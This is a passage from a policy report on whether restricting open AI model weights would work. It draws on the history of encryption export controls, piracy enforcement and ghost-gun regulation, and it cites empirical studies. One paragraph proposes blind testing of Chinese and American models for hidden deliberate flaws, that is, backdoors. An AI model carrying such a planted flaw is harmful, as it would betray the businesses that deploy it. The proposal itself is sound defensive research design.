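Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Junger won on the ground that programmers communicate in source code, but nobody reads weights that way. Printed at one character per weight, K3's would fill more than 900 million pages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not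 its weights.

An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of "pure speech" with a clear claim to the strictest constitutional protection because of how developers make them and what they contain. Supporters of this position could add that researchers learn from weights by analysing them with software. But an object can help people learn without being speech, as a telescope does.

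Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. When ChatGPT names its favourite Beatle, no human is telling another human anything, so the answer is hard to treat as a person's speech. But some laws about weights might still be unconstitutional, such as a ban on models that criticise the president, because it would plainly target ideas.

Even if weights are speech, a government may be able to restrict them for what they do. In 2001 another appeal court, the Second Circuit, considered a program that unlocked DVDs for copying. It accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted and linked to the program, because the law targeted the program's function. Many other sites carried copies, and the program stayed easy to find. Courts have since faced similar arguments over files for 3D-printed guns.

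A developer in China generally has no First Amendment rights when it speaks from abroad, so the challenge would have to come from Americans who want to receive, study or share its weights. They have a good precedent from 1965, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The government would cite the Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But the justices relied on the data that TikTok collects from its users, and weights on an American computer don't collect any.

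Legislators can design a licensing system before courts decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unclear and wants any such system to include First Amendment protections regardless. Based on the withdrawn Bernstein decision, those might be clear standards for refusing a licence, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. These protections would make licensing fairer even if courts decided that weights were not speech. Rules on what federal agencies buy are much safer legally than licensing, because a government can usually choose its own software.

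### Where the comparison breaks down

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, although it can also hide a crime. Weakening it exposed innocent people to thieves. An open model, by contrast, can help its user attack someone else. Making a hacking model harder to get would deprive some defenders of it, but it wouldn't leave a security flaw in everyone's browser for 15 years, as the encryption controls did. Similar controls on dangerous models would therefore probably do less harm than the encryption controls did.

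However, such controls may achieve less than the delay in encryption's spread suggests. Both sides of a conversation need compatible encryption. If one person in ten uses PGP and people contact each other at random, only one conversation in a hundred is private, so small obstacles can hold back adoption for years. A criminal, by contrast, can use an open model without persuading anyone else to install it.

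Regulators have more leverage through hardware than they had in the 1990s, at least for the largest models. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while K3 needs about 18 data-centre chips to run at normal speed.

Strong encryption programs were also easier to produce than leading AI models. A few good programmers could write one from published mathematics, which is how 35 countries came to produce them, while very few companies can train a model like K3. Governments also had no more dangerous next version of encryption to hold back, because a good cipher with a 128-bit key was already strong enough in the 1990s. Each new generation of AI models, however, may bring abilities that the public files lack. The failure to contain PGP is therefore strong evidence against trying to recall GLM-5.3, but much weaker evidence against testing its successor before release.

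### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from incident investigations that record which model an attacker used and whether it ran on an American host, a foreign host or the attacker's own computer. If most serious misuse passed through American hosts, duties on those companies would look much more valuable than they do now. If attackers mostly ran models on their own computers, neither a hosting ban nor a purchasing rule would do much to stop them.

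Regulators would also need to know how much worse off attackers would be without Chinese models. Researchers could give similar groups of testers the best Chinese open model, the best non-Chinese one, or neither, and compare how well they did at finding flaws in test systems. If the first two groups did equally well, even a perfectly enforced ban on Chinese weights would barely reduce hacking. If the first group did far better, researchers would then need to find out how many attackers a ban could keep from getting the file. When a large host or repository withdraws a popular model, they could check whether misuse falls or the same users reappear elsewhere.

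To assess the danger to legitimate businesses, testers could look for hidden behaviour in Chinese and American models without knowing which was which. Repeated findings of deliberate flaws in the Chinese weights would justify restricting their use even if the ban had no effect on criminals. Finding nothing would prove less, since a well-hidden flaw might appear only in circumstances the testers hadn't thought of.

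## Does pressure on users and intermediaries reduce harm? The record of file-sharing enforcement

Free music attracted far more people than PGP, which few wanted badly enough to learn. By early 2001 about 26 million people, most of them ordinary listeners, used Napster to copy songs from one another's computers. Record companies couldn't recall the songs, since anyone with a CD could make another copy, so they put pressure on users and on the businesses that connected them. Film studios and governments later did the same. Economists measured what happened to copying and sales, so this history shows how casual users respond when a file stays available but becomes riskier or less convenient to get.

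### From Napster to networks without a centre

Napster, which started in 1999, built an index of songs from lists sent by its users' computers, but it stored no music. Someone who searched for a song got the address of another user who had it and downloaded the file directly from that user's computer. The company was in much the same position as the host of a closed AI model, because every search passed through its servers.

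Record companies sued Napster, and in February 2001 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the company was probably liable for its users' copying. The court reasoned that Napster knew particular songs in its index infringed copyright, could have blocked them, and benefited from the users they attracted. Napster then had to keep infringing songs out of the index. Its filters never caught them all, and it shut down the service that July.

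By then people had programs that needed no central index. Programmers at Nullsoft, a company owned by AOL, put one called Gnutella online in March 2000. AOL withdrew it almost immediately, but people had already copied it, and others soon worked out how to write compatible programs. A Gnutella search passed from one user's computer to the next until it reached someone who had the song. Kazaa, Morpheus and Grokster, which became popular after Napster, used similar designs. In 2003 a federal judge found that if the companies behind Grokster and Morpheus shut down, their users could keep sharing files with little or no interruption.

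BitTorrent, released in 2001, is an open protocol, a public set of rules that anyone can build into a program, so it didn't need a company. People still needed websites such as The Pirate Bay to find files. Later sites such as Megaupload stored films on their own servers, and sites such as kino.to in Germany organised links to the films.

| Design | Whom the law could reach | What survived |
|---|---|---|
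| Napster's central index | The company that ran the index | Songs on users' computers |
| Kazaa, Morpheus and Grokster | The companies that distributed the programs, and people sharing songs | Programs that people had already installed |
| BitTorrent | Websites that listed files, internet providers, and people sharing files | The protocol and every program that used it |
| Storage and linking sites | The people who ran the sites | The same films on other sites |

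Some file-sharing companies gave in to legal pressure and filtered their networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the lawsuits, says newer programs without filters quickly overtook them (EFF, 2008). Strict duties on companies that host open AI models could likewise drive some customers to run the models themselves.

### When is the company in the middle liable?

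In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony could sell video recorders even though some buyers would use them to infringe copyright, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The file-sharing companies Grokster and StreamCast, maker of Morpheus, relied on that ruling and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in June 2005. The companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising when people copied more. The Court held that a company that promotes its product as a way to infringe copyright is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster closed that November.

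Record companies then tried to hold internet providers liable for their customers' piracy. In 2018 they sued Cox Communications, saying it had ignored more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were illegally downloading songs. A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. An appeal court threw out part of the verdict in 2024 and ordered a new trial on damages.

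On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in Cox's favour. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knowing that particular customers infringe is not enough. Record companies have since dropped similar cases against other providers. RCN, one of the few providers still being sued, has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the major labels' last such suit, Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

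*The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, says the *Cox* decision may also matter for generative AI services. A repository with thousands of general-purpose models or a cloud company that rents out chips looks more like Cox than like Grokster, while an app that advertises fake nude pictures looks more like Grokster. But the Court was interpreting copyright law. A legislature can still require hosts to act on notices about other kinds of harm, though after *Cox* it would probably have to say so explicitly.

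### Threatening the users

People who shared songs on Kazaa revealed their internet addresses to others on the network, so record companies could trace them. In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America began suing individuals. The first defendants had offered an average of more than 1,000 songs each, according to PBS (2003).

*Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) tracked 2,056 Kazaa users in 2003 and 2004, chosen from a pool of 6,000 very active ones. Sharing fell after the legal threats, most of all among people who had offered many files, the group the industry was suing. But plenty of music remained available. If 1,000 people offer a song and 900 stop, a listener can still get it from any of the other 100.

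Less active users seem to have responded as well. The proportion of American internet users who told Pew Research Center that they shared files fell from 28% in June 2003 to 20% at the end of the year, though some users may only have become less willing to admit it.

Sweden tried to deter file-sharers in general with a law that, from April 2009, let copyright owners demand the identities of suspects. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement. An earlier version, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

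France set up an agency called HADOPI to send warnings, first by email and then by registered letter. A third offence within a year could go to a judge, who could suspend the offender's internet account for up to a month. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales were 22–25% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was about 30% for rap and hip hop, which people copied heavily, and only 7% for genres such as classical and jazz. This pattern suggests that some people switched from copying to buying, although the differences between genres were not statistically significant.

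Sales began to rise in March 2009, while the French parliament was debating the law and 18 months before anyone received a warning. They stayed higher for the two years the data covered. The gap with other countries seemed to narrow towards the end, but the data were too noisy to show whether it had. The record labels supplied the data, and their international trade body paid Danaher to present the results.

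*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014), however, found that French internet users who thought they were more likely to be caught were no less likely to use file-sharing networks, after accounting for other influences. The data came from a May 2012 survey of 2,000 people, who on average put the chance of being caught at 36%. HADOPI monitored only file-sharing networks, and people with many friends who copied illegally tended to switch to direct downloads and other sources it didn't monitor.

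Arnold and colleagues think public education, rather than fear of punishment, caused the rise in iTunes sales, but HADOPI's own campaigns began more than a year after sales started to rise. Their survey also took place a year after the sales data ended, and the threat may have deterred fewer people by then. HADOPI sent 2.4 million first warnings between October 2010 and the end of 2013, and only 54 cases led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 people warned. People may take a new threat seriously until they learn how rarely anyone carries it out, which would also explain what happened in Sweden.

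### Closing the biggest site

On 19 January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, which had at one point accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. Its popularity varied widely between countries. In December 2011 nearly 17% of Spanish internet users visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2% of Americans. If the closure led people to pay for films, sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States.

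Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, found this pattern in data from three film studios, which had no control over the findings. Across 12 countries, Megaupload's closure raised revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks. The pattern did not appear at the same time the following year, so the season doesn't explain it. Danaher and Smith couldn't tell whether the increase lasted longer.

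The increase was small compared with the number of people who lost access to the site. About 24 million people in those countries had visited in December, and the closure led to at most 66,000 extra purchases and rentals a week, or one for every 360 visitors. Including sales by other studios would improve the ratio somewhat. Cinemas may have gained nothing, since researchers in Munich and Copenhagen who studied 1,344 films in 49 countries found that the closure slightly reduced box office revenue overall, although the result was not always statistically significant. Blockbusters seemed to gain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Research*. Smaller films may have lost some of the publicity they got from people who had watched them for free.

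German police closed the unlicensed film-streaming site kino.to in June 2011. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) tracked individual users through browsing records covering all of 2011 for 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Before the raid, kino.to received 79% of German visits to unlicensed film-streaming sites, so closing it would have stopped most of that streaming if none of its users had found a replacement.

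After kino.to was shut down, its users reduced their visits to unlicensed sites by only 27%, and visits from Germany as a whole fell by 4.5%. Visits began to recover after about five weeks and were nearly back to their old level by the end of the year. Aguiar and colleagues found no overall increase in visits to cinema websites, legal streaming services or Amazon's DVD pages. They estimate that viewers lost between €1.2 million and €37 million worth of enjoyment a week, with no sign of a benefit to the film industry.

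Publicity about the closure made matters worse. Among people who had never used kino.to, those who clicked on news about it then increased their visits to unlicensed sites by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named other sites or said that viewers faced no legal risk. This group had only 100 people, who may already have been curious about free films. Still, a government that announces the removal of a harmful AI app might be wise not to name competing apps.

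The closure also split up the market. An existing competitor, movie2k.to, and a new site, kinoX.to, each took about a third of the visits, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. To repeat the raid, police would have had to find several operators instead of one.

### Blocking one site or many

In 2012 British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, followed by 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The sites stayed online, and people with some technical skill could still reach them. *Website Blocking Revisited* reports that the first block had only a small effect on total piracy and none on paid streaming, because people mostly moved to other piracy sites.

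The larger blocks worked better. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues) found that blocking 53 sites reduced piracy and increased affected users' visits to legal subscription sites by 7% to 12%. Some of these users took out new paid subscriptions. The 19-site block had similar results. The American film industry's trade association gives money to the researchers' centre, but it had no editorial control, and the same team reported that the first block failed.

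A person who loses one site can try another within a minute. If the next ten don't work either, paying a few pounds a month for a legal service becomes more attractive. This may also be why closing Megaupload raised sales and closing kino.to didn't. Within days of the Megaupload arrests, two competing storage sites stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded, and more sites followed, while kino.to's competitors stayed open.

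For AI, this suggests that deleting one modified model from one repository will achieve little while a quick search still turns up near-copies. Removing most of the easily found versions at once is more likely to change what casual users do, even if every version survives somewhere.

### A better legal service

People also copy less when they can easily get what they want legally. When the American television network NBC removed its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, illegal copying of them rose by about 11%, according to a 2010 study by Danaher and others. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found in 2015 that the streaming service Spotify displaced music piracy. It also displaced about one paid download for every 137 streams, but payments for the streams roughly made up for the lost sales. Spotify therefore reduced illegal copying without any threats, at little or no cost to the industry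 around the time of the study.

In Arnold and colleagues' theoretical model, however, a good legal service gives people less reason to be careful before they receive a warning, because they lose less if the warning scares them off a file-sharing network. This may be true of some users, but in the NBC and Spotify cases more people seem to have switched to the legal option when it was available.

When a raid shut down kino.to in 2011, Germans couldn't yet subscribe to an unlimited streaming service like Netflix, so the same raid might have produced more paying customers a few years later.

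Offering a lawful alternative would reduce only some kinds of AI misuse. A film pirate wants the same film that the legal service sells, but no lawful service can offer someone a fake nude picture of a colleague. An alternative could work for people who use a modified model because hosted models refuse their legitimate requests. If security researchers could quickly get approved access to a strong hosted model, fewer of them would need one without safeguards, and there would be more reason to suspect the people still looking for one.

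### Which kinds of AI misuse are similar?

A teenager who uses a website to fake a nude picture of a classmate has a lot in common with a kino.to visitor. Both want something quick and free that takes no skill, and both may give up if getting it becomes a nuisance. If authorities closed the leading website, a reasonable first guess is that faking would drop by about a quarter among its users, though some of them would probably resume within months.

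Criminals who use AI to make money are more like the people who ran kinoX.to than the people who watched films on it. They will spend days finding a new model or host if the business is profitable enough. Pressure could still raise their costs, but the file-sharing studies mostly measure viewers and listeners, so they provide little evidence of how many such criminals would quit.

Open models are harder to police than pirated films for two reasons. First, people who copy films keep going back for new ones, so blocking a site keeps affecting them, whereas someone who has downloaded a capable model can use it for years without returning to the site. Second, file-sharers exposed their internet addresses to strangers, which is how record companies and HADOPI found them. Someone running a model at home exposes nothing until they send or publish something. These differences matter much less for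 people who misuse AI through an app or website, because they need the service every time.

Music remained easy to get after most of the pressure on Kazaa users. This is the most relevant finding for a few determined attackers, because an attacker needs only one working copy. Enforcement is unlikely to discourage would-be attackers as much as it did kino.to's users. Even if it did, about 15 of 20 would remain, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in the report's earlier example would fall only from 64% to about 54%.

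### A study that could settle it

Researchers could copy the design of the kino.to study. They would need a country that removes a popular service for making abusive pictures, similar countries that do not, and records of the same people's activity from several months before the removal to a year after it. They should compare removing one service with removing many, and separate frequent users from occasional ones. They should also check whether people who read about the removal started using other services.

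The panel would have to be much larger. About 845 of the 5,000 Germans had visited kino.to, but if only 1% of people used the picture service, researchers would need about 85,000 people to observe as many users. People who make abusive pictures are also unlikely to volunteer to have their browsing recorded, and a browser record doesn't show what someone runs on a private computer. So researchers would need to count victims too, using helpline reports and the pictures that social networks remove. Publicity might hide a fall in abuse by leading more victims to come forward, so researchers should ask when each picture was made as well as when it was reported.

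If the number of new victims fell by a quarter and stayed down for a year, the case for pressuring these services would be strong. If it returned to its earlier level within a few weeks, governments would have to keep removing replacements or spend the money on something else. No panel of this kind would be large enough to include the 20 attackers, so evidence about them has to come from investigations of attacks and failed attempts.

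## Does controlling physical parts work when the designs are free? The record of 3D-printed firearms

A downloaded gun design harms nobody until someone makes the gun, which takes a machine, materials and usually some bought parts. Governments couldn't recall the designs, but they could still regulate these objects, and police could count the guns that criminals made anyway. Some misuse of open AI models also depends on objects, such as chips or laboratory supplies, so the police counts give some idea of what controlling those objects might achieve.

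In the United States, a ghost gun is a gun that has no serial number and was made by someone without a manufacturer's licence. Some ghost guns come from a 3D printer, which builds objects in layers from a digital file. Many more come from kits of nearly finished parts.

### The files get out

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted files for a mostly plastic handgun called the Liberator. Within days the State Department told his organisation, Defense Distributed, to take them down while officials decided whether he had needed an export licence. The department relied on the Munitions List, which had also covered encryption software. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were on The Pirate Bay.

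Defense Distributed sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals refused, two to one, to let it publish its gun files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that files published in the meantime would stay online more or less permanently, even if the company later lost. That was a good reason to hold back new designs, but it didn't help with the Liberator, whose files were already online.

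The Trump administration settled the case in 2018, agreeing to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. The files went online on 27 July, and eight states and the District of Columbia sued. On 31 July, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement's permission to publish. He ruled in 2019 that the State Department had changed its position without an adequate explanation.

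In 2020 the government moved export control of most ordinary guns from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose rules normally exempt anything already published. The new rule did not extend this exemption to files that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. Anyone who wants to post such a file generally needs a licence. More litigation delayed the transfer of control over these files until May 2021.

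American export law can therefore treat a file as controlled even after publication, which it doesn't do for AI weights. But the exception has achieved little. It doesn't bind foreign websites, and Americans can still share files privately with one another unless a state law forbids it. *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) reports that printed guns work much better than they used to, partly because people openly collaborate on the designs.

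### From files to kits

Most criminals didn't use the design files while they could buy a kit. Sellers left the frame or receiver slightly unfinished and claimed it wasn't yet a firearm, so they could sell it without a serial number or a background check. According to The Trace (2024), a news organisation that covers gun violence, many kits took no more skill to assemble than flat-pack furniture.

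A federal rule that took effect on 24 August 2022 closed much of this gap. According to the Justice Department, the rule requires sellers to run background checks before selling a kit that lets someone readily make a gun, and it clarifies which parts need serial numbers. People who may legally own a gun can still build one at home.

Manufacturers and gun owners argued that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had no power to make the rule. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Court held that the rule was "not facially inconsistent" with the Gun Control Act of 1968, meaning that at least some kits count as firearms under the Act. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that manufacturers can still argue that the rule doesn't cover their particular products.

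The rule's largest target was Polymer80, which The Trace reports made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at American crime scenes from 2017 to 2021. By 2024 the company had effectively closed, after lawsuits and the loss of much of its market. As far as anyone knows, no AI developer has a comparable share of the models that people misuse. Polymer80's closure also stopped its supply of new kits, whereas closing an AI developer would not stop people from copying weights it had already released.

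Some states went further. California's main law took effect on 30 June 2022 and, with later additions, generally bans possessing an unserialised gun as well as selling one. The state had first tried registration, letting owners apply from 2018 for a serial number after a background check. By the end of 2023 it had received applications for 7,784 guns. Over the same period police recovered 37,064 ghost guns, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California’s Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024). Presumably, the people the state most wanted to register were the least likely to apply.

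### The counts, year by year

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives national figures to 2023, and the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) gives the state's figures to 2025. A dash means the agency's report gives no figure.

| Year | Privately made guns traced by ATF | Conversion devices in that total | Ghost guns recovered in California |
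|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | 344 |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – | 695 |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 1,593 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 5,579 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 10,969 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 10,194 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 8,471 |
| 2024 | – | – | 8,345 |
| 2025 | – | – | 6,940 |

Excluding conversion devices, small parts that turn an ordinary pistol or rifle into a machine gun, the national count fell from 24,308 to 21,674 in 2023, or about 11%. The total including these devices barely changed, which on its own makes the federal rule look useless. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because another table in ATF's report gives a lower number of conversion devices for the two years.

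Conversion devices nearly doubled that year, although possessing an unregistered one was already a serious federal crime. People can print them or buy them ready-made, and the kit rule restricted neither source.

In California, ghost gun recoveries fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025 but were still more than four times the 2019 figure. The number of crime guns with serial numbers fell by only 2% over the same period, so a general drop in gun crime probably doesn't explain most of the change. There is also no sign that criminals replaced ghost guns one for one with ordinary guns.

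The timing also fits the rules fairly well. California's quarterly count peaked at 2,894 in the third quarter of 2021, before either rule, but it was still 2,755 in the second quarter of 2022. The largest drop came between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, just after both rules had taken effect. However, cities and victims had already been suing kit companies, and the pandemic crime wave was ending.

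City figures are less consistent. New York police told The Trace that recoveries fell from 436 in 2022 to 400 in 2023. But they had already recovered 382 in 2024 by the time the article appeared that November, so the fall may not have lasted. In Baltimore the number fell from 516 to 347 and was still falling in 2024.

### Guns the police never find

All these figures count only guns that police found and recognised as ghost guns, so they can change while the actual number of ghost guns stays the same. ATF thinks better training explains part of the national rise. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, suggest that some of California's increase may reflect police enforcing the new registration law. The figures also miss some ghost guns, because some carry fake serial numbers and some police forces don't report everything they seize.

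The survey *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) estimated that 2.9 million American adults owned about 10.1 million privately made guns in December 2024. About half of the guns had serial numbers. ATF traced 92,702 privately made guns over seven years, equal to less than 1% of the estimated total, so most owners are probably hobbyists whose guns never appear in a crime report.

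The estimate is rough because only 138 people in the survey owned such a gun. One man said he had 100, and including him would raise the total to 12.8 million. Some owners may also have counted ordinary guns they had assembled from regulated parts.

Fletcher and colleagues also asked about each owner's latest acquisition. Among owners who had acquired their latest gun in the past two years, 67% had undergone a background check, compared with 45% of those whose latest gun was older. The 2022 rule should have produced such a difference, but the recent group had only 40 people, and Fletcher and colleagues say their sample was too small to test the rule directly.

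Police will keep finding guns made from kits sold before the rules for years. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention cites court documents showing that one company sold more than 200,000 kits into the state in about six years. Even if every ghost gun that police recovered from 2018 to 2023 had come from those kits, more than 160,000 would be left. Recoveries could therefore decline slowly even if the rules stopped almost all new sales.

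Police at least reduce the number of guns when they seize one, but seizing a laptop that holds a model's weights doesn't affect the other copies, which may include the owner's backup.

### Printed guns

About 16% of the homemade guns in the survey were printed, compared with 34% from kits and 32% from unfinished frames or receivers. The survey doesn't show how often criminals used each kind, and neither the California counts nor ATF's separate the kinds. ATF made it easier for police to record printed guns in its tracing system only in August 2024. Kits dominated before the rules. De Biasi and colleagues found that the kit maker Polymer80 accounted for 84% of the 3,147 homemade crime guns that police recovered in Los Angeles and San Diego in roughly 2020 and 2021.

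So the fall in California's figures is mainly evidence about kits. It does not show that the law curbed printed guns, which may have been a small but growing share of a shrinking total. Police believe the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in Manhattan in 2024 was printed, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*. A background check on kit buyers would not have affected someone who printed the gun himself.

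People who print guns to sell are easier to catch because they need customers. ATF describes a convicted felon in Wisconsin who printed guns in his basement, without needing a supplier, and traded some for methamphetamine. Investigators learned of the sales, searched his home in November 2021 and found several printers. One of his plastic pistols worked and did not set off an airport metal detector. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

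### Making the printer refuse

Lawmakers have since turned to regulating the printers. On 27 May 2026 New York's governor signed a law that would require new 3D printers to refuse to print gun parts. The printer, or a service connected to it, would compare each design with a library of known parts and reject anything too similar. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, reports that the requirement won't begin before 2029, and may begin later if an expert group decides the technology isn't ready.

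California's governor signed a similar law, AB 2047, on 26 September (*Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, Governor of California, 2026). It exempts existing printers, and its main requirement will not take effect until ASTM, a private standards organisation, issues a standard (*California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, Udinmwen, 2026). Stevenson, who writes for the 3D printing trade and opposes such laws, predicts in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that the standard will never come because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects. A company that sells shape-recognition software, and so also has an interest, told Lieb that the technology is ready.

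False alarms could be a serious problem even with good software. In a hypothetical state where printers receive 10 million jobs a year, 10,000 of them for gun parts, a filter that catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 9,500 gun parts and 99,900 harmless objects. Most people would notice the law only when their printer refused a harmless job. A determined user could get around the filter by altering the design or buying one of the millions of older machines.

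The Association of 3D Printing supports both laws, yet its chairman told Lieb they won't work. The laws might still discourage casual users, but nobody has data on that yet.

Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington tightened their rules on 3D-printed guns or the files used to make them in 2026, according to Kiowa County Press' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. Laws against files face the free-speech objections that Bernstein raised about encryption code, and Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that the Supreme Court's decision on kits didn't address those objections. A California law will require people to buy gun barrels through licensed dealers from July 2027, which could affect home builders who print other parts but buy the barrel.

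### Britain bans possession

Britain banned almost all private handguns in 1997, and possessing one normally carries a prison sentence of at least five years, whether it was made in a factory or printed. Buyers of most ammunition also need a certificate, so someone who prints a gun still has to find a way to get ammunition.

In most recent years, criminals have shot dead about 20 to 35 people in England and Wales, compared with roughly 18,000 in the United States in 2023. The American rate per person is about a hundred times as high. Britain had far fewer shootings long before 3D printing, so the gap doesn't measure how well its law has controlled printed guns. But British gun deaths have not clearly risen since the Liberator files appeared, even though British criminals have more reason than American ones to print a gun.

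A possession law also lets police act before anyone gets hurt. In 2017, officers searching for drugs in the London home of Tendai Muswere, a student, found parts of a printed gun. He was jailed in 2019, in what police believed was the first British conviction for making one. But the officers found the parts by luck, and possession laws depend on police having some other reason to search.

In the Australian state of New South Wales, possessing a digital blueprint for a gun without authorisation has been a crime since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A similar law on dangerous AI models would let police charge a suspect who hadn't yet attacked anyone. It would have to define the forbidden models narrowly, though, because people also download general-purpose models such as GLM-5.3 for ordinary work.

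Strict laws may also leave attackers with worse weapons. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, mainly with homemade guns that jammed repeatedly. He killed two people nearby but never got inside. This benefit of strict laws will shrink as the designs improve.

### What does an AI attacker have to buy?

Kits were a good target for regulators because few companies sold them and each new gun needed another kit. The physical things that people need to misuse AI vary much more.

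| Input | Is it scarce? | Can anyone trace it? | Does the attacker need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | Yes | Large orders, usually | For running the biggest models at scale, but rarely for one attack |
| A home computer | No | Hardly | Yes, but almost any good one will do |
| Synthetic DNA | Fairly, since most laboratories order it | Yes, if the supplier checks customers and keeps records | For some biological attacks |
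| Ordinary laboratory equipment | Less so, because people also buy it second-hand | Poorly | For most biological attacks |
| Ingredients for explosives | Some are | Where sellers must check buyers | For many bombs |

Synthetic DNA is the closest match to a gun kit. An attacker may need it, few people can make it well at home, and a supplier can recognise many dangerous orders. Controls on it also have similar weaknesses. Some suppliers don't screen orders, and the new American rules leave older DNA-making machines in laboratories, much as California's law leaves old printers in homes.

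The European Union already restricts some ingredients for explosives. Since 2021, members of the public have needed a licence to buy certain chemicals, if their country allows such sales at all, and sellers must report suspicious transactions. These rules apply whether the buyer got instructions from an AI model, a book or a friend.

Chips are more like printers than kits because they have many legitimate uses and can be used for harm repeatedly. Halving the supply of kits should eventually halve the number of new kit-built guns, but halving the number of chips in private hands might not prevent any attacks, since an attacker needs only a few. Controls on chips and cloud services can still limit misuse that requires thousands of chips.

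Fraud, fake pictures and much hacking require no special physical object, so the gun record gives little reason to regulate objects in these cases. Regulators would do better to focus on bank accounts, apps or the security of the target.

A biological attacker might also be less like the typical gun-kit buyer than the table implies. Many kit buyers wanted to avoid a background check with as little effort as possible. Someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory may also spend months finding a careless supplier. California's 37% fall is therefore a poor estimate of the share of attackers that DNA screening would stop. Screening might stop a larger share, because making DNA is harder than printing a gun, or a smaller share, because the attackers are more determined.

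### Separating the rules from other causes

Researchers could test the federal rule's effect by comparing states that regulated kits before August 2022 with states that had no law of their own. The rule should have changed less in the first group, so if ghost guns fell equally in both, something else was probably responsible. Comparing California with the rest of the country is less useful, because its main law and the federal rule took effect only eight weeks apart.

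Testing whether the kit rules caused the decline would require monthly figures that count kit-built guns, printed guns and conversion devices separately. If the rules were the cause, kit-built guns should fall first, while printed guns stay level or rise. A general fall in crime should reduce all three, along with ordinary guns. Kit companies' sales records would show whether purchases dropped when the rules began or when the lawsuits did.

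Police would also have to identify guns the same way every year. Researchers could have specialists re-examine a random sample of stored guns from each year, without telling them the year, and correct the counts for any guns that officers misclassified. They should then check whether shootings also fell, since a criminal who switches to a stolen pistol lowers the ghost-gun count without making anyone safer.

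Regulators can't wait for a comparable series of biological attacks. They could instead pay testers to place disguised orders for harmless DNA that screening software ought to flag, in countries with and without a screening law. If suppliers caught far more of these orders after a law took effect, and suppliers elsewhere did not improve, much of the improvement would be due to the law. Testers who are refused should also try several other suppliers, as a real attacker would.

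## What has the law achieved against abusive image generators?

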